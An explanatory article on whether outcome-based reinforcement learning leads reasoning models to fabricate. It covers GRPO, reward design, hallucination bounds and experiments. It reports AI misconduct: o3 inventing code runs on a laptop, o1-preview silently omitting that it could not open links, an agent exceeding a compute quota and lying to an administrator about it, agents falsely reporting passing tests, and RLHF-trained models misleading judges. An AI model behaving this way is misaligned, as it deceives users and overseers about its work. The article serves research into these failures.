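# Outcome-based reinforcement learning as a cause of fabrication in reasoning models

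## What is outcome-based reinforcement learning, and what fabrication is blamed on it?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring the result of its work, regardless of how the model reached it. It is central to making reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long stretch of working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Reasoning models do much better than earlier language models at mathematics and programming, but they sometimes state things they have no basis for, such as a birthplace they never learned or a test run that never happened. Some researchers suspect that the scoring causes part of this, since a grader that checks only the result may reward a false claim as readily as a true one.

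### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model a question and samples several complete answers. A grader scores each answer, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats with new questions. The grader can be a program, another model or a person. A program that checks answers against a known solution, a set of tests or a proof is called a verifier.

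The quantity that the training tries to raise is the expected reward, which *KDRL* (2025) gives in its simplest form:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[\,r(o,q)\,]$$

Here $q$ is a question from the training set $Q$, $o$ is a response that the model $\pi_\theta$ samples for it, and $r$ is the score. Whether the response is true matters only to the extent that $r$ depends on it.

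The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek took a pretrained model and trained it by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic, skipping the usual stage in which a model imitates worked examples. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A rule compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, and a compiler ran submitted programs against prepared test cases. A second reward, of equal weight, checked that the reasoning was between the proper tags. Neither reward assessed the content of the reasoning. After 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million graded answers, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, the kind of gain that leads developers to use outcome-based rewards.

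### How a score becomes a change in the model

DeepSeek's training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares answers with their siblings. It samples a group of $G$ answers to one question, collects their rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, and gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

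The advantage measures how far an answer's reward is above or below the average reward for answers to the same prompt. According to *DRACO* (2026), a positive advantage makes each token of the answer more likely in its context, a negative advantage makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves its probability unchanged.

Suppose a model writes 16 answers and the verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If four are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets about +3.87 and the others about −0.26 each. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare correct answer, whether the model reached it by reasoning or by luck. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. An admission of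 ignorance scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, which is the starting point of the argument that outcome reward encourages guessing.

A variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation and uses only reward minus group mean. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains the objection to dividing: on very easy or very hard questions the rewards hardly vary, and dividing by a small number can make the updates unstable. According to work that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reviews, GRPO with large groups in effect maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which rises with $p$, the model's chance of earning the reward on a question. The division therefore changes how much weight each question carries, but on any one question the training still favours whatever earns the reward more often, which limits how much the choice matters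 for fabrication.

Under outcome supervision, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is the answer's normalised reward. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this as a theorem and notes that if an answer succeeds because of one good step in the middle, the update reinforces everything else in it equally, including irrelevant preamble and filler. It reinforces a false sentence in a successful answer in the same way.

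This is easy to overstate, though, because *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) contains a proof that, on average and with large groups, the uniform advantage still gives each token the credit it is due, meaning the amount by which that token changed the chance of success. Training makes a stock phrase more likely when it appears in a good answer and less likely when it appears in a bad one, so if it appears equally often in both, these effects cancel. A false sentence with no effect on the reward should therefore become neither more nor less common in the long run, while one that raises the chance of reward should become more common. Real groups are small (16 in DeepSeek's case), so there is still plenty of noise around that average.

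### Outcome reward and process reward

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or final state, not on how the model reached it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as an indicator function, worth 1 when the verifier accepts the answer and 0 when it does not. A process reward scores the individual steps of the reasoning or the work, and the total is the sum of those scores:

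$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_{1:t})$$

where $x$ is the problem and $z_{1:t}$ the steps up to step $t$. The trade-off is practical. Outcome rewards are cheap wherever a verifier exists, but they carry no information about which step caused the success or failure. Process rewards give denser feedback, cost more to collect, and are easier to game if the developer specifies them badly. GRPO can use either. In the process version, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps from that point on, so tokens in different places can receive different credit.

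Outcome-based and process-based training can produce equally good answers but reasoning of different quality. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics in both ways. One version learned from its own samples that reached the right final answer. Another learned to imitate human-written solutions step by step, which the team counted as a process-based method. With the same voting procedure at the end, the first got 23.5% of final answers wrong and the second 22.3%. Among solutions with a correct final answer, human raters found at least one bad step in 19.8% from the first and 11.4% from the second. The raters disagreed often enough that the ranges overlap (7.9–31.7% against 4.8–18.0%), so the gap is only suggestive. There is less doubt that final-answer checking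 accepts solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) also reports this problem, but notes that its own mathematics dataset probably exaggerates it.

Commercial models are rarely trained on only one of these kinds of reward. DeepSeek built the released R1 in several stages, some of which trained it to imitate selected examples. The last stage of reinforcement learning combined verifier rewards for reasoning problems with scores from reward models, which predict what people would prefer. The reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, not the reasoning behind it. DeepSeek used these preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Verifiers check answers against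 known solutions, while reward models judge how a response comes across, so false claims can earn reward from them in different ways.

Much less is public about OpenAI's models, which are the subject of many of the complaints. OpenAI (2025) stated in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* that it had trained the o-series with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, but it gave no reward formula. We can reasonably infer, but not confirm, that o3 learned mainly from outcome rewards.

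### What the reward is blamed for

Fabrication here means that a model states an answer, action, result or explanation as fact without any basis for it. Critics blame outcome reward for four different kinds.

The most familiar kind of fabrication is the invented answer, in which the model makes up a date, name or citation because the question requires one. On PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. It also answered more questions correctly, 59% compared with 47%. OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, and that finding the cause would take more research. These figures don't show whether reinforcement learning is to blame, since o1 was also trained with it.

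Reasoning models also invent actions and tool results. A reasoning model usually works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, files and instructions. When the scaffold offers no way to run code, the model may still write that it ran some and report invented output. One hypothesis is that the model learned to do this in training where the tools were always present.

An overclaim is a false report of finished work that conflicts with the model's own record. For example, a coding agent might report that all tests pass when its log shows that it never ran them. The suspected cause of overclaims is rewarding models for tasks that only appear complete.

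The last kind of fabrication is an invented account of earlier reasoning. A user asks how the model arrived at something it wrote a few messages ago, and the model describes a method it did not use. It may no longer have access to its earlier reasoning, because some systems delete the reasoning trace between messages.

A single conversation can contain all of these kinds of fabrication, and a model that invents a calculation will often invent an explanation for it when the user objects. It is still useful to distinguish them because they may have different causes. A reward that encourages guessing at birthdays may have nothing to do with a false claim to have run a program. Some fabrications may also be bluffs, meaning claims that earn reward because the grader cannot tell that they are false. Whether a fabrication is a bluff depends on what the grader could check during training, which a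 transcript from a finished model does not show.

### Fabrication, error and lying

A model can be wrong without fabricating anything. If it copies a misprint from a document the user supplied, or slips in a long multiplication, its answer still has a basis, though a bad one. A wild guess stated as fact is a fabrication even when it turns out to be right. The word "hallucination" blurs this distinction because people usually use it for false answers, whether or not those answers have a basis. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, for instance, defines it as a model confidently generating an answer that isn't true, and attributes it to training and evaluation that reward guessing.

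A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog treats lying as generating statements that the model believes to be false, so a false answer given in error is not a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) bases its test on the same distinction and argues that many supposed measures of honesty actually measure accuracy. The larger models it tested were more accurate but no more honest, and many leading models lied when pressured to do so. Accuracy scores are therefore poor evidence about lying, and a rise in false answers after training does not show that a model has learned to deceive.

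Sometimes the record gives evidence of what a model believed. *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving*, published by The Verge, reported that OpenAI researchers asked o1-preview for a brownie recipe with online references before its release in 2024. The model wrote in its reasoning trace that it could not open web addresses, but carried on without telling the user, so ignorance does not explain the omission. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, found something similar in o3 and o4-mini, in a test that strongly nudged the model towards a goal. An agent with a budget of 100 compute credits was told not to change its quota, but raised it to 500. When a system administrator asked about it, the agent replied that it had stayed within the original limit and made up another explanation for its success.

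Most transcripts are less informative. OpenAI does not show users the raw reasoning traces of its o-series models, so outsiders generally see the false claim but not what preceded it. Even the trace is only text the model wrote, and a trace with no mention of a missing tool is compatible with deceit, confusion, or something more like improvisation. Language models learn from human writing, and a human programmer who reports running a script on a laptop is usually telling the truth. A model can reproduce such a sentence without planning to mislead. It is therefore safer to ask whether a reward makes unfounded claims more frequent than whether it makes models lie.

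### The first list of suspects

The hypotheses about o-series models originated with Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab that tested a pre-release version of o3 and published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* in April 2025. Its testers had noticed that o3's output described actions the model could not have taken. According to a Transluce passage quoted by Futurism, o3 generated justifications for such output when users questioned it, including the claim that it had run the computation on an external MacBook Pro and copied the results into ChatGPT.

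To see how common this was, Transluce used investigator agents, built on Anthropic's Claude, to converse with target models and try to draw out false claims about their actions. Each target model went through 400 zero-shot conversations, in which the investigator started without examples, and 500 few-shot ones, in which it had some, except that o3 went through 2,000 few-shot conversations. The targets included OpenAI's o-series reasoning models and GPT-series models, and the o-series models made these false claims more often. Transluce counted 71 claims of having run code on an external laptop.

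Transluce warned against reading the scores as a general comparison of the models. The investigator searched for one behaviour, so its transcripts are not a sample of ordinary use, and a model can score badly because the investigator's approach happens to work well on it. The counts show that the behaviour recurs, but not how often a user would encounter it.

Transluce then offered candidate causes, some common to all language models and some particular to the o-series:

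- Pretrained models already hallucinate, and later training may not remove the habit.
- Graders who cannot check a claim may reward it for being convincing.
- Models tend to go along with a user's assumptions, including the assumption that they can run code.
- A model that had tools in training may behave as if it still had them when it does not.
- Rewarding only correct final answers may encourage blind guessing on problems the model cannot solve.
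- Pretending to use a code tool may improve accuracy on some training tasks, and the pretence may then spread to others.
- Without its reasoning from earlier turns, a model may have to invent an account of what it did.

Only some of the seven explanations require an outcome reward. The first could apply to a model that never went through reinforcement learning, and the last concerns what software removes from the conversation after training. Transluce could question the finished models but could not retrain them with a different reward, so its investigation did not establish which explanations were correct.

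## How can the reward be told apart from other causes?

To establish that outcome reward causes fabrication, a researcher has to show that the same model would have fabricated less under a different reward. Outsiders cannot retrain o3, but they can still narrow down the possible causes, because the rival explanations predict that fabrication will appear at different points in training and in response to different questions.

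### Errors inherited from pretraining

The simplest alternative explanation is that models already fabricate before reinforcement learning begins. *Why language models hallucinate*, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proves that a well-trained base model should make certain errors even if every sentence in its training text is true.

The proof links writing true statements to recognising them. Take a set of plausible statements, of which the set $V$ is valid and the set $E$ is not. Now imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The language model can serve as the judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and as an error otherwise. If $\mathrm{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items this judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the rate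 at which the model itself writes errors satisfies

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is small when incorrect statements far outnumber correct ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the probability that the training text gives them. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because whenever it is not zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. A calibrated model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore write false ones.

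For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory gives an estimated error rate. Suppose the training text contains ten birthday statements: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two other people. Two of the ten statements are about someone who appears only once, so the "singleton rate" is 20%. Alan Turing worked out that this rate estimates the chance that the next item drawn will be new. About one in five further questions will therefore be about a person whose birthday the model has never seen, and if the model gives a date, it will almost certainly be wrong.

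Ten statements are far too few for the theorem to guarantee anything. With $N$ training statements and a singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$, it states that, with at least 99% probability,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, a million statements guarantee an error rate of only 7.7%, while a hundred million guarantee 18.0%. The often-quoted rule that the error rate is at least the singleton rate is the limit for very large training sets. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who also worked on the later paper, had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which left out prompts and the option of answering "I don't know".

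If pretraining is the cause, invented answers should already be common before reinforcement learning and should occur mostly on questions about rarely mentioned facts. The theorem about rare facts hardly applies to a false claim to have run a program, because a model could not have read in its training text whether it ran something a minute ago.

The bound also applies only to calibrated models. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors but is badly calibrated, and OpenAI argues that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models. Later training can break the calibration by making a model abstain more or guess more. It can also remove errors that a model can correct by reasoning. When the researchers asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, whereas the reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and counted one. Reasoning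 cannot recover a birthday that the model never saw, however long it continues. Pretraining therefore explains why errors arise but not why they persist, which the same paper attributes to tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance.

### Training on human approval

Chat models usually also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's ratings scores the responses. If raters mistake confident errors for correct answers, a model can earn reward by making its errors convincing, even when training includes no reward for correct final answers.

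In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with rewards that nobody had designed to be exploitable. In a reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, another model of that size wrote Python solutions to algorithmic problems. The team hired 45 people to judge answers from before and after the training, on 250 questions per task. Judges had three minutes with the passage, or ten minutes with a program, which they could run on their own tests.

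Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, judges accepted its answers far more often afterwards. In the reading task, acceptance rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built from ratings of similar arguments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. In programming, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

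The programming result is less about human preference than the paper's title suggests. The team had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so it gave a program a reward of 1 for passing the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. It chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with about 2.4 simple tests each. The rule is an outcome reward with a weak verifier, and training on it produced programs that were harder to read but still passed the judges' own tests.

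The evidence on fabrication itself is thinner. The reading model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but Wen and colleagues concluded from reading the transcripts that judges found the later inventions more convincing. In one example, the trained model backed a wrong answer with invented statistics about open-access publishing, and the judge cited them as a reason for agreeing. The experiment shows that a reward can make falsehoods more persuasive. It does not show whether a reward makes them more common, because the team did not count how often each version invented something.

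An appendix reports retraining the models with a strict reward, given only for a correct choice or for a program that passed every test. Correctness now improved, and judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the flawed rewards. This is evidence against blaming outcome reward in general, since the models trained on the purest outcome reward in the experiment misled people least. In the reading task, however, the strict reward didn't depend on the argument at all, and the arguments became generally unconvincing, so judges tended to mark themselves unsure. Those arguments could still contain as much fabrication as convincing ones, so the result doesn't rule out the strict reward as a cause.

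### Going along with the user

A user who asks "What output did you get when you ran it?" assumes that the model ran something. A model that tends to accept such assumptions will make up an output, and this tendency would explain the fabrication without any reward for correct answers. If this is the cause, false claims should be more common when a question assumes the falsehood than when it asks directly whether the model ran anything.

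*PhantomBench* (2026) compares reasoning and non-reasoning models on prompts about terms and entities that do not exist. Some prompts ask whether the thing exists, while others presuppose that it does by asking for its meaning, date or place. Reasoning models were more likely than non-reasoning models to abstain on the first kind but did substantially worse on the second. This pattern fits a model that can question a premise when asked about it but doesn't check it otherwise, though it doesn't show how the model came to behave that way.

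Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to agree with the user. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* explains that the reward signal has to combine correctness, helpfulness, product policy, safety and what users tend to prefer. A model could learn to accept a user's assumptions from the preference part, without any contribution from the correctness part. Removing the false premise from the prompt would show whether the premise matters, but researchers would have to change the reward to find out which part taught the model to accept it.

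### Playing a human

Soon after o3's release, some users noticed it claiming to have spent a weekend or an afternoon reading documents that it had processed in seconds. Several commentators doubted that this was lying in any useful sense, because no user would believe the claim and o3 had nothing to gain if one did.

One proposed explanation is that the model was improvising. A chat model continues a transcript in which one of the characters is an assistant. Where its training leaves the assistant's circumstances vague, it fills them in with human ones, such as a weekend or a laptop. This explanation predicts fabrications that would be ordinary for a person and absurd for a program, including many that bring no advantage. The lost weekend fits well. The MacBook Pro in Transluce's transcripts is a less clear case, because claiming to have run a calculation supports an answer, which training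 may have rewarded.

Other commentators replied that a claim can be useless in conversation and still have earned reward in training. If a second model graded o3's work against a list of criteria, it might have counted a sentence about an afternoon spent checking sources as a sign of thoroughness. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened because o3's reward is unpublished. The two accounts can also both be true, since a large amount of outcome-based training might weaken what the model learned earlier about what the assistant is, and the improvisation would then return.

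Testing saved copies of a model from each stage of training could separate these possibilities. If the pretrained model already makes up weekend activities when it writes the assistant's part, and reinforcement learning does not change how often this happens, the reward is not needed to explain the fabrication. If the rate rises only when the grader has access to such sentences and can reward them, improvisation alone does not explain the increase.

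### Long reasoning without reinforcement learning

Some reasoning models were trained without reinforcement learning. Their developers used distillation, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in which an ordinary model learns to imitate long reasoning traces, usually from a stronger model. If distilled models fabricate in the same way, the cause may be the imitation or the long reasoning rather than the reward.

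In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), Yao, Liu and colleagues sorted 12 reasoning models by training method and compared each with a non-reasoning counterpart. They tested the models on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA (4,326 questions) and the easier TriviaQA (17,944), and another language model graded the answers. The table gives the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

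| Training | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on reasoning traces, then RL | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| RL only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| SFT on reasoning traces only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

The first row shows that outcome-based reinforcement learning does not always damage factual accuracy, and the last row shows that other things can damage it too. The team concluded that the full sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning reduces hallucination, while either stage alone increases it.

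The comparisons do not support so strong a conclusion. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was compared with itself with reasoning switched off, so both sides had the same training. DeepSeek-R1 was compared with the finished DeepSeek-V3 chat model, not the pretrained model on which DeepSeek built R1. The smaller GLM model was not compared with its true starting point either, which its developer had not released. Only the larger GLM model was compared with its own base model, which it beat by 0.6 points on SimpleQA and 2.7 on TriviaQA.

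The comparisons in the RL-only row are better because the team had the starting model in all three cases. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell sharply, from 45.4% to 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero and from 54.5% to 34.4% for DeepMath-Zero. But accuracy falls by the same amount whether a model invents an answer, says "I don't know" or gives no answer. Some of the failures were not fabrications. In one of the team's examples, DeepMath-Zero repeats the same sentences until it runs out of space and never answers. A grader model found this kind of repetition in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong outputs on SimpleQA, compared with 5.6% for the larger GLM model. The team suspected that the losses came mainly from the instability of reinforcement learning, which does not imply that the reward favours invention.

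Calibration bears more directly on unfounded confidence. Yao and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times and treated the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. They then measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, trained only by reinforcement learning, and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, trained only by fine-tuning. Calibration can evidently worsen without any outcome reward.

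The same data are evidence against the simplest form of another explanation, that any heavy retraining makes a model forget facts. On average, the larger GLM model's parameters moved nearly 300 times as far from their starting values as DeepMath-Zero's did, yet GLM gained accuracy and DeepMath-Zero lost it. However, the two models had different base models and different data, so those differences could also explain the result. The team acknowledged that it had only analysed released models and had not run the training itself.

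*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the finding in the first row of the table as debated. It contrasts that finding with a comparison by Li and Ng, in which reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after fine-tuning.

Long reasoning may itself cause fabrication, whatever training produced it. A developer can test this without retraining by changing how much a model reasons before it answers. *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks a model's statements against a controlled reference world, reports such a test. GPT-5.5 had an overall hallucination rate of 4.8% both with reasoning off and on its high setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at the maximum, with most of the increase coming from causal questions, where its rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. In *PhantomBench*, the open model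 GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less on medium reasoning than on low, although at medium and high it often ran past the length limit.

More reasoning at the time of answering therefore makes little difference overall in these tests, except possibly on causal questions. This weakens the idea that longer reasoning alone causes fabrication. It is not evidence for or against the reward as a cause, because the trained parameters stayed the same across settings, except perhaps for Claude, whose no-reasoning baseline was its non-thinking version.

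### More answers, more errors

A model can also produce more false answers because it answers more questions. OpenAI described o3 this way in April 2025, and its PersonQA figures allow a rough check. On SimpleQA, its other factual test, OpenAI reported accuracy and hallucination rates that add up to 100% for o3, 99% for o4-mini and 91% for o1. This suggests that both rates are shares of all questions and that the remainder are questions the model did not answer. The last two columns below assume the same is true of the PersonQA results.

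| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither | Errors as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

Out of 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. At o1's error rate per answer, the extra answers would have raised the number of errors from 16 to about 23. The other ten errors come from o3's higher error rate per answer. A greater readiness to answer could explain these too, even if o3 knew no less than o1, because o1 had probably skipped the questions it was least likely to get right, and any model that attempted them would make more mistakes.

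It explains o4-mini less well. OpenAI expected this smaller model to do worse because small models know less about the world. But a gap in knowledge leads to a false answer only if the model answers instead of declining. o4-mini got fewer questions right than o1, yet it left fewer than half as many unanswered.

None of this is an alternative to the reward as an explanation. A reward that gives nothing for abstaining is an obvious candidate for what makes a model ready to answer. The PersonQA figures show that o3 answered more often than o1, but they cannot show why. GPT-5.5's rate of about 5% on *HalluWorld* doesn't show that OpenAI has since solved the problem, because keeping track of a controlled world is a different task from recalling facts about people.

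### Experiments that isolate the reward

Comparing two released models is the weakest way to test whether the reward causes fabrication. The models may differ in size, pretraining data, fine-tuning examples, tools and the instructions that the developer adds to each conversation. They may also differ in several rewards. If o3 fabricates more than o1, any of these differences could be responsible, and publishing more benchmark scores for the same two models will not show which.

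Comparing a reasoning model with the model it was built from removes differences in size and pretraining. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) did this for eight models that reason about images, built on Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. On five visual tests, all eight scored worse than the models they were built from. The paper attributes the decline to "the reasoning paradigm itself". That may be right, but the phrase covers training on reasoning examples, reinforcement learning and the habit of writing at length, so it doesn't single out the reward.

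A better comparison is between the same model immediately before and after reinforcement learning, because any change then comes from that stage, though not necessarily from what the reward favours. Thousands of updates on mathematics problems could make a model worse at recalling birthdays under almost any reward, and a model that has learned a new answer format may appear less truthful because the grader misreads its answers. This ambiguity remains for the RL-only models that Yao and colleagues examined.

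The strongest design trains two copies of one model on the same questions, with the same algorithm and for the same number of steps, and changes only the reward. Both copies then share most side effects of training, so a difference in fabrication can be attributed to the reward if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs. Wen and colleagues came close to this design by training with both flawed and strict rewards, though they measured whether people believed wrong answers rather than fabrication. A third copy, rewarded at random, helps show how much change comes from the training procedure alone, because random rewards carry no information about which answers are better.

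Such an experiment also needs to record abstentions and failures to finish separately from false answers. Otherwise a reward that teaches a model to say "I don't know" will look as harmful as one that teaches it to make up answers. The main obstacle is cost, because academic teams can afford to run this comparison on models with a few billion parameters but not at the scale of o3 and its successors. A clear result in a small model shows that a reward can cause fabrication, but whether it did so in a particular commercial model depends on how closely that model's training resembled the experiment.

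## Why would rewarding correct answers teach a model to guess?

Rewarding only correct answers may teach a model to guess because even an unlikely guess has some chance of being rewarded. Suppose a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct then gets an average reward of $p$, while "I don't know" gets 0. Answering therefore has a higher average reward whenever $p$ is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where a random date has one chance in 365 of being right.

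A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and abstention still scores 0, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 1, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Ordinary 0/1 scoring has no penalty ($L = 0$), so the threshold is zero.

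A developer can set the same thresholds without negative scores by giving partial credit of $t = L/(1+L)$ for abstaining and 0 for an error. The two schemes are interchangeable in GRPO because they differ only by a shift and a rescaling, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. The incentive to abstain depends on where the score for abstaining falls between the scores for an error and a correct answer, and 0/1 scoring gives abstaining the same score as an error.

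Training can make a model guess habitually, as it can with any behavior that raises its reward, even if the model doesn't know $p$ or reason about its score. How quickly this happens depends on how often guesses succeed. If a model picked birthdays at random, only about 4% of groups of 16 answers would contain a correct date, and it would learn nothing from the rest. It would learn to guess much faster from a math problem that it half understands and gets right on one attempt in three.

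### Tests that give no credit for abstaining

Most of the tests that developers use to compare models also follow the 0/1 rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a software patch passes a set of tests. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so a plausible fabrication may still score higher than "I don't know".

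*Why language models hallucinate* has two versions, one of which *Nature* published in April 2026. Both prove that when a grader scores every response 1 or 0, and scores abstentions 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. The proof assumes that each question has a finite list of plausible responses, one of which earns the point. At least one response therefore has some chance of earning it, while an abstention has none. On a question where no response earns the point, guessing and abstaining both score 0.

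The survey is only indirect evidence about training, because a benchmark score does not change a model's parameters. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use these scores to choose their data, architectures and algorithms, and so select models that guess. This is plausible, but the paper contains no training experiment, and one of its examples suggests that this selection has limits. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it answered fewer SimpleQA questions correctly than the earlier o4-mini. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The calculation applies more directly to reinforcement learning, because the 0/1 score can be the training signal itself, as it was for correctness in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

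As a remedy, the 2025 preprint from OpenAI proposed adding the scoring rule to each question. Each prompt would include an instruction to answer only if confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, with an explanation that a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. (For a threshold of 75%, the preprint gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* version.) The preprint uses the term "behavioral calibration" for a model that, whatever the threshold, answers when its chance of being right is above it and abstains otherwise. An outsider can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence.

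The *Nature* version calls such questions "open rubric" questions and adds experiments with finished models. One experiment repeated the SimpleQA comparison but told both models that only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini declined 1.5% of questions, down from 63.2%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, while its errors rose to 76.7%. Per 100 questions, it gave 5.8 more correct answers and 55.9 more incorrect ones, so about 9% of the extra answers were correct. With a penalty of just over a tenth of a point per error, the extra answers would have lowered its score. The result also shows that a reasoning model can keep the ability to abstain and use it depending on its instructions.

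A second experiment tested whether the usual scoring discourages a method of reducing hallucinations. Each of four models answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the model kept its first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table compares each model's score with and without this check.

| Model | Accuracy, no scoring rule stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
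|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would reject the check if they looked only at accuracy but adopt it if they counted errors. Most of this difference comes from counting errors rather than from announcing the penalty, since the check also raised every model's score when the graders applied the penalty without announcing it. Even without the check, all four models scored higher when the graders announced the penalty than when they didn't.

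They still guessed too much. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Training that rewarded guessing could explain this, but so could a poor ability to estimate their own chances of being right.

### What happens to a group of eight answers

A single GRPO update shows how abstention loses ground in training. Suppose a model answers one question eight times and produces two correct answers, four wrong ones and two replies of "I don't know". Under 0/1 reward the group's average is 0.25. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the average is −0.25. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

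| Response | Number in group | Advantage under 0/1 reward | Advantage with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | +0.75 | +1.25 |
| Wrong | 4 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

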